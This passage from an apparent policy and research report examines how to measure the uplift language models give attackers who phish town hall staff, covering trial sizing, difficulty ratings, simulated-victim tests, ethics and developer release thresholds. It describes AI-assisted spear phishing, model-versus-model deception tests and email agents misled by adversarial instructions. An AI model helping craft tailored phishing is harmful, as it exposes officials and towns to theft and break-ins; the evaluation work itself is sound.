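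Real differences can be greater. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent the same fake PayPal email to 150 students in each of three colleges. Among those who opened it, 74% of arts and social science students clicked, compared with 55% in natural sciences and mathematics and 20% in engineering and IT. These figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.27. Town halls probably differ less than an arts college and an engineering college, so this value is best treated as a pessimistic case.

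| ρ within an office | Town halls per group, 4% against 10% | Town halls per group, 7% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 113 |
| 0.02 | 29 | 138 |
| 0.07 | 42 | 200 |
| 0.27 | 93 | 448 |

At a ρ of 0.07, the five groups would need 210 town halls for the larger difference and 1,000 for the smaller one. A study of 210 is realistic for a state or national association of municipalities, but a study of 1,000 would be a very large undertaking, even in a country with as many local governments as the United States. Differences between writers would raise ρ further, since each novice attacks one office.

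Researchers could largely avoid this drawback by sending both kinds of email within each office, so that every office served as its own control. But then a person who recognised one email might warn colleagues about the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to fit how participants influence one another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) instead divided employees at random into 30 groups to make warnings within departments less likely.

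Trials in town halls should also measure the effect of warnings between colleagues, because these warnings work better against generic emails than against tailored ones. Researchers can capture this effect by assigning each office as a whole to one trial arm.

The results need analysing both by person and by office. Analysis by person, with an allowance for clustering, gives the change in each official's risk. Analysis by office gives the chance that an attacker gets in at all. At the password rates above, and if colleagues acted independently, an attacker would have a 20% chance of getting into an office of 12 with the weaker email and a 42% chance with the stronger one. Detecting this difference would take about 65 offices per group.

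Experts disagree about how demanding the statistics should be. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Their example of the smallest effect worth detecting is a fivefold uplift, but that threshold would be far too high for phishing. A trial just large enough to detect a fivefold rise, from 4% to 20%, with 95% power would have only about a 39% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 10%.

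*Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims. At 80% power, that raises the required sample from 280 people per group to about 475. *Principles and Guidelines* also notes that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. If the true rise were from 4% to 7% rather than to 10%, the original requirement of 280 per group would rise to about 900.

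*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expresses doubt that any objective calculation can give the best size for an uplift study. It gives more weight to understanding how people use the model, and suggests a group of at least 100 to detect a success that happens about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. This reasoning suits phishing less well than biological weapons, where one success is alarming. Almost any phishing message gets some clicks, so what matters is how many more people click when the attacker uses a model.

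Failing to find a difference between a model and a specialist does not show that the model is no better. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the gap lies within limits set beforehand. If both click rates were 10%, confirming that they differ by less than 3 percentage points would take about 1,700 people per group, before allowing for clustering.

### Rating how hard an email is to spot

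Comparing results from the many phishing exercises that public bodies already run is no substitute for a trial, because the emails vary too much. A NIST presentation lists ten click rates, ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%, to show that a click rate means little without context. If a town's click rate falls from 20% to 8% after a training course, the second email may simply have been easier to spot.

The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect. The rater first counts the email's cues, which are visible features that might give it away or draw the reader in. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling errors, a link that hides its true address, time pressure and a generic greeting. Each instance counts separately, so three spelling errors count as three cues.

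The rater then scores how well the story fits the recipients, which the guide calls premise alignment. The rater gives each of five elements an even score from 0 to 8, adds the first four, which make the email more believable, and subtracts the fifth, which covers relevant training and warnings. The scores below for Alder's two emails are illustrative.

| Element | Full mailbox | Footbridge drawing |
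|---|---|---|
| Resembles a workplace process | 4 | 6 |
| Relevant to the recipient's work | 2 | 8 |
| Fits current events | 0 | 8 |
| Raises concern about not clicking | 6 | 4 |
| Training or warnings (subtracted) | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 24 |

A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The rater combines this category with the number of cues.

| Number of cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
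|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| 9 to 14 | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| 15 or more | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

If the mailbox warning has nine cues and the footbridge email has four, the warning is moderately to least difficult to detect and the footbridge email is very difficult to detect. A 10% click rate would therefore be more worrying for the warning than for the footbridge email.

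The scale helps interpret click rates, but it can't convert one exercise's rate into another's. Its categories are broad, and the scores depend on the rater's knowledge of the workplace. *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) describes an experiment in which the host organisation asked for an email of moderate difficulty. The researchers made three versions that differed only in whether the link appeared as a web address, a button or ordinary text. That difference adds or removes about one cue, which would seldom move an email into another category even if it affected clicks. The scale also doesn't correct for a spam filter that blocks half the messages, or for a click rate calculated only from opened emails.

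Comparing only emails of equal rated difficulty would remove much of the effect of tailoring, which the trial set out to measure. Dawkins and Jacobs note that an email with strong premise alignment is close to what people often call spear phishing, and tailoring works largely by raising the premise alignment score. The difficulty rating is better used to check that the generic message is a fair baseline. If that message is rated "least difficult", almost any competent email would beat it.

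### Simulated victims and model judges

Field trials take months, so developers often replace the human victim with a model. Meta's CyberSecEval 3 includes a phishing test in which one model tries to deceive another over several messages and a third scores the attempt. OpenAI's o1 system card describes a similar test, where one model tries to persuade another to hand over money. These tests take hours, deceive no real people, and let developers compare many models under the same conditions.

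The weakness of simulated victims is that their gullibility depends on their instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested models that handle email on a user's behalf and found failure rates above 97% under some instructions optimised to expose weaknesses. It puts the rate for people in simulated exercises at roughly 9% to 20%. The paper is about the security of email agents, and its models were not meant to imitate officials, but it shows that a tester could make a simulated victim look far more gullible than real staff by changing its instructions. The rate at which simulated victims fall for an attack is therefore little evidence of the rate among town hall staff.

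Such tests might still rank models correctly, though that needs checking too. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) has a model play the victim while a program refines social media phishing over successive generations. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting strategies might not work on people. Repeated refinement makes this problem worse because it can select messages that exploit a quirk of the simulated victim.

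Other tests use a model as a judge. The tool in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* uses a model to score emails for suspicion, relevance and quality, and the scores help to select templates for later emails. The accompanying trial is a rare check of model judgments against human behaviour. Just over half of the people who received the AI-written emails clicked, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all of those emails and GPT-4o flagged very few, so neither model's judgments were useful for predicting clicks.

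Using human raters avoids that problem, but their ratings still don't measure clicks. Participants in a study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues rated the model-written examples 4.17 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.77 for the reported phishing. Francia and colleagues point to the Phishing Email Suspicion Test as a better approach because it compares laboratory ratings with what happened to emails in the field and treats the two as separate measures.

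Persuasion tests are a less direct measure of phishing uplift. The UK AI Security Institute has studied how conversations with models change people's political opinions. Its research has a clear advantage over tests with simulated victims because it involves real people. But changing someone's mind about a policy is a different task from getting a busy clerk to open a link, which may work because the clerk doesn't stop to think about the email.

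Existing exercises could show whether any of these substitutes works. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports failure rates for each template in a year-long programme of more than 13,000 emails. Researchers could give those templates to a simulated victim or a judge and see whether its rankings match the employees' failure rates. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a substitute task should explain at least 25% of the variation in held-out results. A test that met this standard could still leave three quarters of the variation unexplained, so it might be good enough to decide which models deserve a field trial but not to replace the trial.

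### Deceiving people at work

A realistic trial has to deceive its participants, so asking for consent beforehand would spoil the result. Czybik and colleagues did not seek individual consent at Braunschweig, and staff could not opt out. Neither institution had an ethics review board of the kind common in the United States, so the researchers obtained approval from the administration, data protection officers, the security officer and the elected staff council.

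The researchers justify this by citing the low risk and the benefit to staff, and they argue that the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. That argument is stronger for generic emails than for tailored ones, since nobody would otherwise have compiled profiles of 4,010 employees. The researchers did reduce the risk by keeping the profiles on their own machines and deleting the personal data afterwards.

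Francia and colleagues chose an openly announced survey because sending deceptive emails about real coworkers and projects could have put participants, their colleagues or their employers at risk.

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a more intrusive case, in which a university trains a model on its staff's correspondence and uses it to phish them. This would invade the staff's privacy, and it would be a poor test of what an outside attacker could do with only public information.

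Trials in public bodies raise further problems. The footbridge email uses the name of a real engineering firm, which has not agreed to take part and might lose the council's trust. Researchers would have to ask the firm's permission or invent a firm, and emails from an invented firm would probably get fewer clicks. An elected councillor has no employer who can approve the exercise on the councillor's behalf. If a record of who clicked became public, an opponent could use it in an election.

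Analysing results by office can also compromise anonymity. In a town hall with 12 staff, a result for "the finance department" may identify one person. An outside body could keep the record of which results came from which office and publish only pooled figures. The council could approve the trial in public months ahead without giving a date, and staff could learn afterwards what happened and withdraw their data. Advance notice would lower click rates somewhat, but comparing offices given a week's notice with offices given several months' notice would show by how much.

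The novices need limits too, because the trial teaches them to deceive. They could work on supervised computers, hand every email to a reviewer and never learn which officials responded. Supervision would also keep the baseline group from secretly using a model. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest restricting laptops, blocking websites and letting participants admit cheating afterwards without penalty.

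### How quickly a result ages

A model can change before a trial is over. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests while the researcher's team was preparing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer accessible. A trial should therefore use a fixed version throughout. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but for other models the developer has to guarantee access to that version.

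Even a perfectly run trial measures one model, used by people with the skills they have at the time. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguish how well people can use a model today from how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Current performance can be measured now, but anyone worried about future attacks needs to know how well people will use the model after that practice.

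The baseline also changes as search engines gain AI features. A model's relative uplift could fall from one year to the next because the baseline attacker has improved, even while attacks succeed more often.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift between trials, by predicting it from a new language model's scores on standard tests. Fitting the statistical model for these forecasts would require uplift results for many earlier language models under similar conditions. Phishing trials have tested only a handful, with different lures, recipients and baselines each time, so there is too little comparable data.

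Repeating part of the trial every year would be more reliable. Towns that already run exercises could send the original generic message to some offices, emails from a frozen older model to others, and emails from a current model to the rest. Suppose the older model's click rate was 10% last year and is 7% this year, while the new model's is 12%. Comparing the new model with last year's figure would show an improvement of only 20%, because officials or filters have become harder to fool. Comparing the two models in the same year shows an improvement of 71%.

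## Whether phishing uplift should count in decisions to release a model

A trial in town halls could show how much a model helps phishing attackers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not promised in their safety frameworks to act on such a result. The frameworks set release thresholds, which are levels of measured capability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or withhold a model. These thresholds are meant for disasters, and phishing of public bodies mostly causes far smaller losses.

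### What the developers' frameworks cover

In 2023 OpenAI graded its models from low to critical on four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit this definition. When it announced the change, it said that it deals with persuasion by limiting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

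Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. It probably mattered less for phishing than it seems, because the replacement rules are mostly about politics, and a phishing email can get Ruth Alder to click on a drawing of a footbridge without changing her opinions.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Phishing of public bodies clearly meets one of them.

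| OpenAI's criterion | Phishing of public bodies |
|---|---|
| Plausible route to severe harm | Doubtful for phishing alone, stronger if it opens the way to a critical system |
| Measurable | Clicks and passwords are, but most of the later harm is not |
| Severe | No, unless one break-in leads to a disaster |
| Not achievable with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost | Yes: tailored emails to 38,704 local governments cost about $1,160 instead of $135,000 |
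| Immediate or impossible to remedy | Sometimes: a payment may be gone at once, but staff can lock an account |

Phishing could still count as part of cybersecurity, which OpenAI tracks. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The time needed to research each victim was such a bottleneck, and GPT-4 had largely removed it by 2023. OpenAI evidently reads the wording more narrowly, because it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The wording about hardened targets might also, oddly, exclude a fully automated attack on a town hall with no second login check, because the town hall is poorly protected.

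The next level, "Critical", concerns unknown software flaws and novel attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company's model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. The evidence it described concerned finding and exploiting software flaws, not deceiving people. OpenAI released the model two days later with added safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released to the public. The thresholds may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

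Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage human efforts to control them, and one concerns automated research. None covers cyber offence, persuasion or phishing, so an operation like the Russian one Anthropic documented, which used its model to phish diplomats, could not trigger any of them. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and separate research.

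Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one threshold for cyber attacks and another for harmful manipulation. Both require additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind introduced the manipulation threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and still calls it exploratory. To reach it, a model must be able to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it. A single email with a link fits this description poorly, and a model that spent weeks corresponding with a minister's aide under a false name would fit it better.

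DeepMind's framework also has lower thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. So far DeepMind has set them only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, though it says it may add others. If it added one for cyber attacks, phishing would fit there more naturally than anywhere else in the three frameworks.

### The rules in Europe, California and New York

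OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. The document sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

A phishing campaign could conceivably cost $1 billion in total, but if a thousand towns each lost $1 million, those losses would probably count as a thousand incidents. Phishing alone would reach the $1 billion threshold only if one message let an attacker into something like a payment system or a power grid. The model would also need to have contributed materially, and an investigator would have trouble showing that an email written by a person would have failed.

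The document divides cyber risk into three tiers. The lowest covers help with known methods of attack and explicitly includes coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A model falls in the middle tier if it gives small groups of attackers substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to scale. OpenAI's examples for this tier combine greater volume with technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws, whereas mass spear phishing involves only greater volume.

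OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation, but the examples it gives are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. It has no measured tiers for this risk and thinks monitoring after release is usually a better remedy than testing before release. These are one company's interpretations of rules that bind it, and a regulator could take a broader view, for example of an attack on every member of a parliament. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation in its template for such documents. The template draws mainly on the European code.

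California's SB 53 has already led Anthropic to cover cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. These duties do not limit phishing uplift, and a stolen password in a town hall is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. But both states' laws rely on frameworks that developers write themselves, so a developer could add phishing to its framework without new legislation.

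### The argument for counting it

The case for counting phishing anyway rests on four premises: models help people who phish public bodies, those bodies cannot handle the extra attacks, the total harm is large even though each case is small, and a developer can reduce that harm.

The evidence that language models lower the cost of phishing is strong, and the evidence that they raise its success rate is reasonable. At Braunschweig, tailored messages written by small models drew 1.8 times as many clicks as generic messages sent to comparable staff. But that result shows what models in general add to phishing, and someone deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much more it would help attackers than the models they already have.

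Suppose a new model achieved a click rate of 15% among the same staff. Its relative uplift would be 2.5 compared with the 5.9% for generic messages, but only 1.4 compared with the 10.4% that the small models achieved. Attackers could already get 4.5 of the 9.1 extra clicks per 100 messages without the new model.

Nobody has made the second comparison for a current model. A new release may match the Braunschweig expert, who reached 24.2%, which would give it a relative uplift of 2.3 over the small models. It may also add very little, since Brachten found no significant difference between GPT-4o and its smaller version, and in Texas GPT-4 only matched a professional writer.

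Public bodies differ in how many more attacks they can absorb. A ministry with a security team can absorb a good deal more, and even a small town can require a second login check and a phone call before urgent payments. Many small towns have done neither, or have nobody to repair the damage after an attack. The claim that public bodies cannot absorb more attacks is too strong in general but close to true for these towns. However, it also applies to generic phishing, which a large number of their staff already fall for, so it supports helping the towns at least as much as it supports restricting the model.

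### Small losses and large totals

A single campaign gives a very rough idea of how large the total harm might be. If an attacker sends one email to each of the 38,704 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States, and tailoring adds 4.5 percentage points to the click rate, as it did at Braunschweig, the attacker gets about 1,740 extra clicks.

- **Theft:** if 2.35% of those clicks bring in money, as in the estimate by Heiding and colleagues, there are about 41 extra thefts. At $250,000 each, close to what Alkmaar lost, they cost about $10 million.
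- **Recovery:** if 44% of the people who click also give away a password, as in Texas, there are about 770 extra stolen passwords. At 300 hours of work each and $40 an hour, dealing with them costs about $9 million.

The extra harm is then about $19 million, but most of the inputs to this estimate are weak. The 2.35% figure comes from lawful marketing, a typical theft is surely smaller than Alkmaar's, and a second login check would protect many of the accounts. The estimate also leaves out harm that has no obvious price, such as leaked records, a disrupted emergency line or a foreign government reading a minister's mail.

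Losing $250,000 could be a crisis for a town of 4,000 people. But causing $1 billion in extra harm would take about 50 such campaigns, and causing $100 billion would take more than 5,000. Clerks would become suspicious long before then. The total harm is therefore small by the frameworks' standards, even though it is large for local government.

If the aim is to minimise expected harm, one could fairly object that the frameworks use the wrong standard. A thousand losses of $1 million add up to as much as one loss of $1 billion, and counting them as separate incidents doesn't make the victims any better off.

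However, developers have a practical reason to treat phishing differently from engineered pandemics. A developer cannot wait for the first engineered pandemic to learn whether its model was dangerous. Phishing harm is frequent, modest and visible, so a developer can release the model, watch for misuse, and tighten its safeguards in response. This reasoning fails for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

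### What a developer can stop

The hardest premise to defend is that a developer can reduce the harm, because anyone with copies of the small open-weight models used to write the Braunschweig emails can keep using them, whatever OpenAI or Anthropic does.

Refusing suspicious requests is a weak safeguard because a malicious email can be identical to an honest one. An engineer repairing a footbridge might well ask a model to write an email saying that a drawing is out of date and linking to the corrected version. A phisher could make the same request, word for word, and the only difference would be where the link leads.

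Because phishing is rare, even an accurate filter would refuse mostly honest users. If one in 10,000 requests for a work email came from a phisher, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would refuse about 110 honest users for every phisher it stopped. Developers have made models better at refusing requests that are recognisable as hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for an earlier model. That result is little evidence of whether Astra would refuse a phisher who asked for a polite email to a clerk.

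A developer that hosts the model can recognise a phishing campaign more easily than a single phishing email. Someone preparing to phish a thousand town halls has to compile a thousand profiles, invent senders and write a thousand similar requests, and this pattern is visible in the account's activity. Suppose one in 20 accounts that profile hundreds of named people belongs to a phisher. Of every 2,000 such accounts, the same filter would flag 90 phishers and 19 honest users. Recruiters, sales teams and political campaigns do similar work, so a person would still need to review an account before closing it.

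Monitoring requires a company to inspect what its customers write, and it can miss a careful attacker who splits the work among many accounts. The attack on ten AI policy experts would have been far too small to stand out. Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, though they give up some capability if the hosted models are better.

### The marginal-risk argument

Developers sometimes argue that releasing a model adds little risk because similar models are already available. This argument is unusually strong for phishing, but its weakness is that every developer can make it. If five companies offer equally capable models, withdrawing all five might change a great deal even though withdrawing any one of them would change almost nothing.

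The argument can also justify a long series of small increases in capability. If each new model is 10% better at phishing than the one before, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the success rate is 2.6 times what it was. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in about 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

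Both companies nevertheless allow comparisons with other models when deciding what safeguards are enough. DeepMind regards the added risk from releasing its own model as probably low if similarly capable public models have weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

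Most of Anthropic's conditions apply to this argument. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on the argument, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report.

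Even if all developers acted together, they could not return phishing to what it was before language models, because the Braunschweig models are already public. Developers can influence only what newer models add. A hosted model that matched the expert's 24.2% would add nearly 14 percentage points, and safeguards on it would be worth having until an open-weight model caught up. The value of that delay depends on how officials use it. Eight months is long enough for most towns to turn on a second login check, but if they don't, the safeguards will only postpone the harm.

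The argument is also much stronger against withholding a model than against monitoring its use. Withholding a model denies it to millions of honest users, so only a large benefit can justify doing so. Monitoring has much smaller downsides, and a modest reduction in phishing may be enough to justify it.

### Four ways to count it

A developer that accepts some part of the case could respond in at least four ways.

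| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold for phishing uplift | The developer has to act on the result | Trials are slow, and attackers have other models |
| Published measurement without a threshold | Towns and regulators learn the size of the problem | The developer can ignore the result |
| Phishing as part of a wider cyber or manipulation threshold | Captures attacks that combine several kinds of help | Technical skills may crowd phishing out |
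| Account monitoring and help for defenders | Can start now, and stronger defences also stop attacks made without AI | Misses small campaigns, and depends on towns taking up the help |

A hard threshold for phishing uplift would be difficult to sustain. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic concluded that it could not commit alone to everything it recommends for the industry, because less careful developers might continue while it paused. A company is unlikely to make an unconditional commitment about phishing if it will not make one about biological weapons.

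Publishing a measurement is a much smaller commitment than making release depend on it. Anthropic already issues a risk report every three to six months, and one of these could include a yearly phishing result. The result would need to appear with the baseline and the results for human writers, or it would soon be as misleading as the comparison "54% against 12%". A bad result would embarrass the developer but not oblige it to act, though it would give towns and insurers better figures than they have now.

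Including phishing in a wider cyber threshold makes sense because harm depends on a chain of steps. Suppose a model doubles the number of stolen passwords, makes attackers 1.5 times as likely to reach valuable systems from a stolen account, and makes them 1.5 times as likely to profit once there. Together, these individually modest effects multiply the harm by 4.5. A test of phishing alone would miss more than half of that increase, and a test of software exploits alone could miss all of it. OpenAI's framework already makes this connection in one place, where it mentions successful social engineering (manipulating people) as something a model might need to carry out an attack without human direction.

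Under a wider threshold, a model's phishing ability might still have no effect on the result. Astra reached the Critical level through its ability to exploit software, and would have done so regardless of how well it wrote phishing emails. The wider threshold should therefore test complete attacks on realistic organisations, including some as poorly protected as a town hall.

Monitoring combined with help for defenders is the only option that needs no new measurement. For Astra, OpenAI refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and a similar approach could limit mass profiling. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, calls for giving defenders advanced AI and strengthening public institutions. It lists weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems that have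 persisted for decades. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the first proposal because it sells the AI it wants defenders to use. A town whose accounts have no second login check probably needs to add one before it adopts another model.

Help with defenses such as a second login check matters more than monitoring, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose half of all phishers who use AI rely on hosted models, and monitoring stops 30% of them. Monitoring would then prevent 15% of AI-assisted phishing, or less if some of those phishers switch to open-weight models. A second login check that blocks 70% of attempts to use a stolen password would prevent 70% of the resulting break-ins, whether a person or a model wrote the email.

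For hosted models, the best combination is probably monitoring, help for defenders and a published yearly measurement of uplift. The case for an uplift threshold is stronger when a developer is about to release a model's weights, because the developer will no longer be able to monitor users or reverse the decision.

### A sample threshold

A usable threshold has to specify a baseline, an outcome, a population and an effect size, as well as what happens when a model crosses it. Google DeepMind (2026) has shown that a developer can run part of the test this requires. Its study of manipulation randomly assigned participants to a baseline without AI or to one of two conditions with a model, and measured behaviour as well as attitudes. But those participants interacted with the model directly, whereas a phishing trial has to measure people who only receive its messages.

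One possible version for town halls would look like this:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Baselines | Novices with only web search and ordinary software; novices who also have the best open-weight model already available |
| Outcome | Share of people sent a message who submit a password on a harmless test page |
| Population | Staff of town halls with about 12 employees |
| Size | At least 1 percentage point above each baseline, at the low end of the 95% interval |
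| Consequence | Hosted model: closer monitoring of accounts that profile many people. Open-weight model: no release until the developer has shown that added protections work |

Comparison with the search-only baseline measures how much AI helps overall, and comparison with the open-weight baseline measures how much this release adds. Requiring both keeps a developer from dismissing a large total effect without checking how much the release contributes, and keeps critics from attributing to a new model the uplift that older models already provide.

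The amount of uplift that counts in a release decision should depend on the harm it would cause. If staff act independently, raising the password rate from 4% to 5% raises the chance that at least one of a town hall's 12 employees gives away a password from 39% to 46%. That is about 70 more town halls in every 1,000, which seems enough to justify some action. Someone who considers 70 too many or too few can choose a different limit, but should say how many extra break-ins they would accept.

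Suppose the trial has 100 town halls (1,200 people) in each of three groups, with the moderate resemblance between colleagues assumed earlier (ρ = 0.07).

| Novices' tools | Passwords submitted | New model's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 24 of 1,200 (2%) | 6 points (3.7 to 8.3) |
| Existing open-weight model | 48 of 1,200 (4%) | 4 points (1.5 to 6.5) |
| New model | 96 of 1,200 (8%) | |

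The new model crosses the threshold, since the low ends of both intervals are above 1 point. Its relative uplift is 4 over search alone and 2 over the existing model.

If only 66 people (5.5%) gave a password to novices using the new model, that rate would be 3.5 percentage points higher than with search alone (interval 1.5 to 5.5) and 1.5 points higher than with the existing model (interval −0.8 to 3.8). AI would clearly have helped, but the new model might have added nothing beyond the existing one, so it would not cross the threshold.

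A more cautious developer could reach the opposite decision from the same data. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Under that rule, the high end of the interval matters, and at 3.8 points it is well above the threshold of 1. A release rule therefore has to specify what the developer does when the evidence is unclear. Acting only on clear evidence is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can add safeguards later, but the cautious rule is better for open weights because a mistake can't be undone.

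Even this modest trial needs 300 town halls and takes several months, and developers release new models more often than that. A developer could run the trial once a year and use quicker tests in between to decide whether a new model is different enough to need its own trial. Those tests would first have to predict how real officials respond, and no phishing test with simulated victims has yet been shown to do that.
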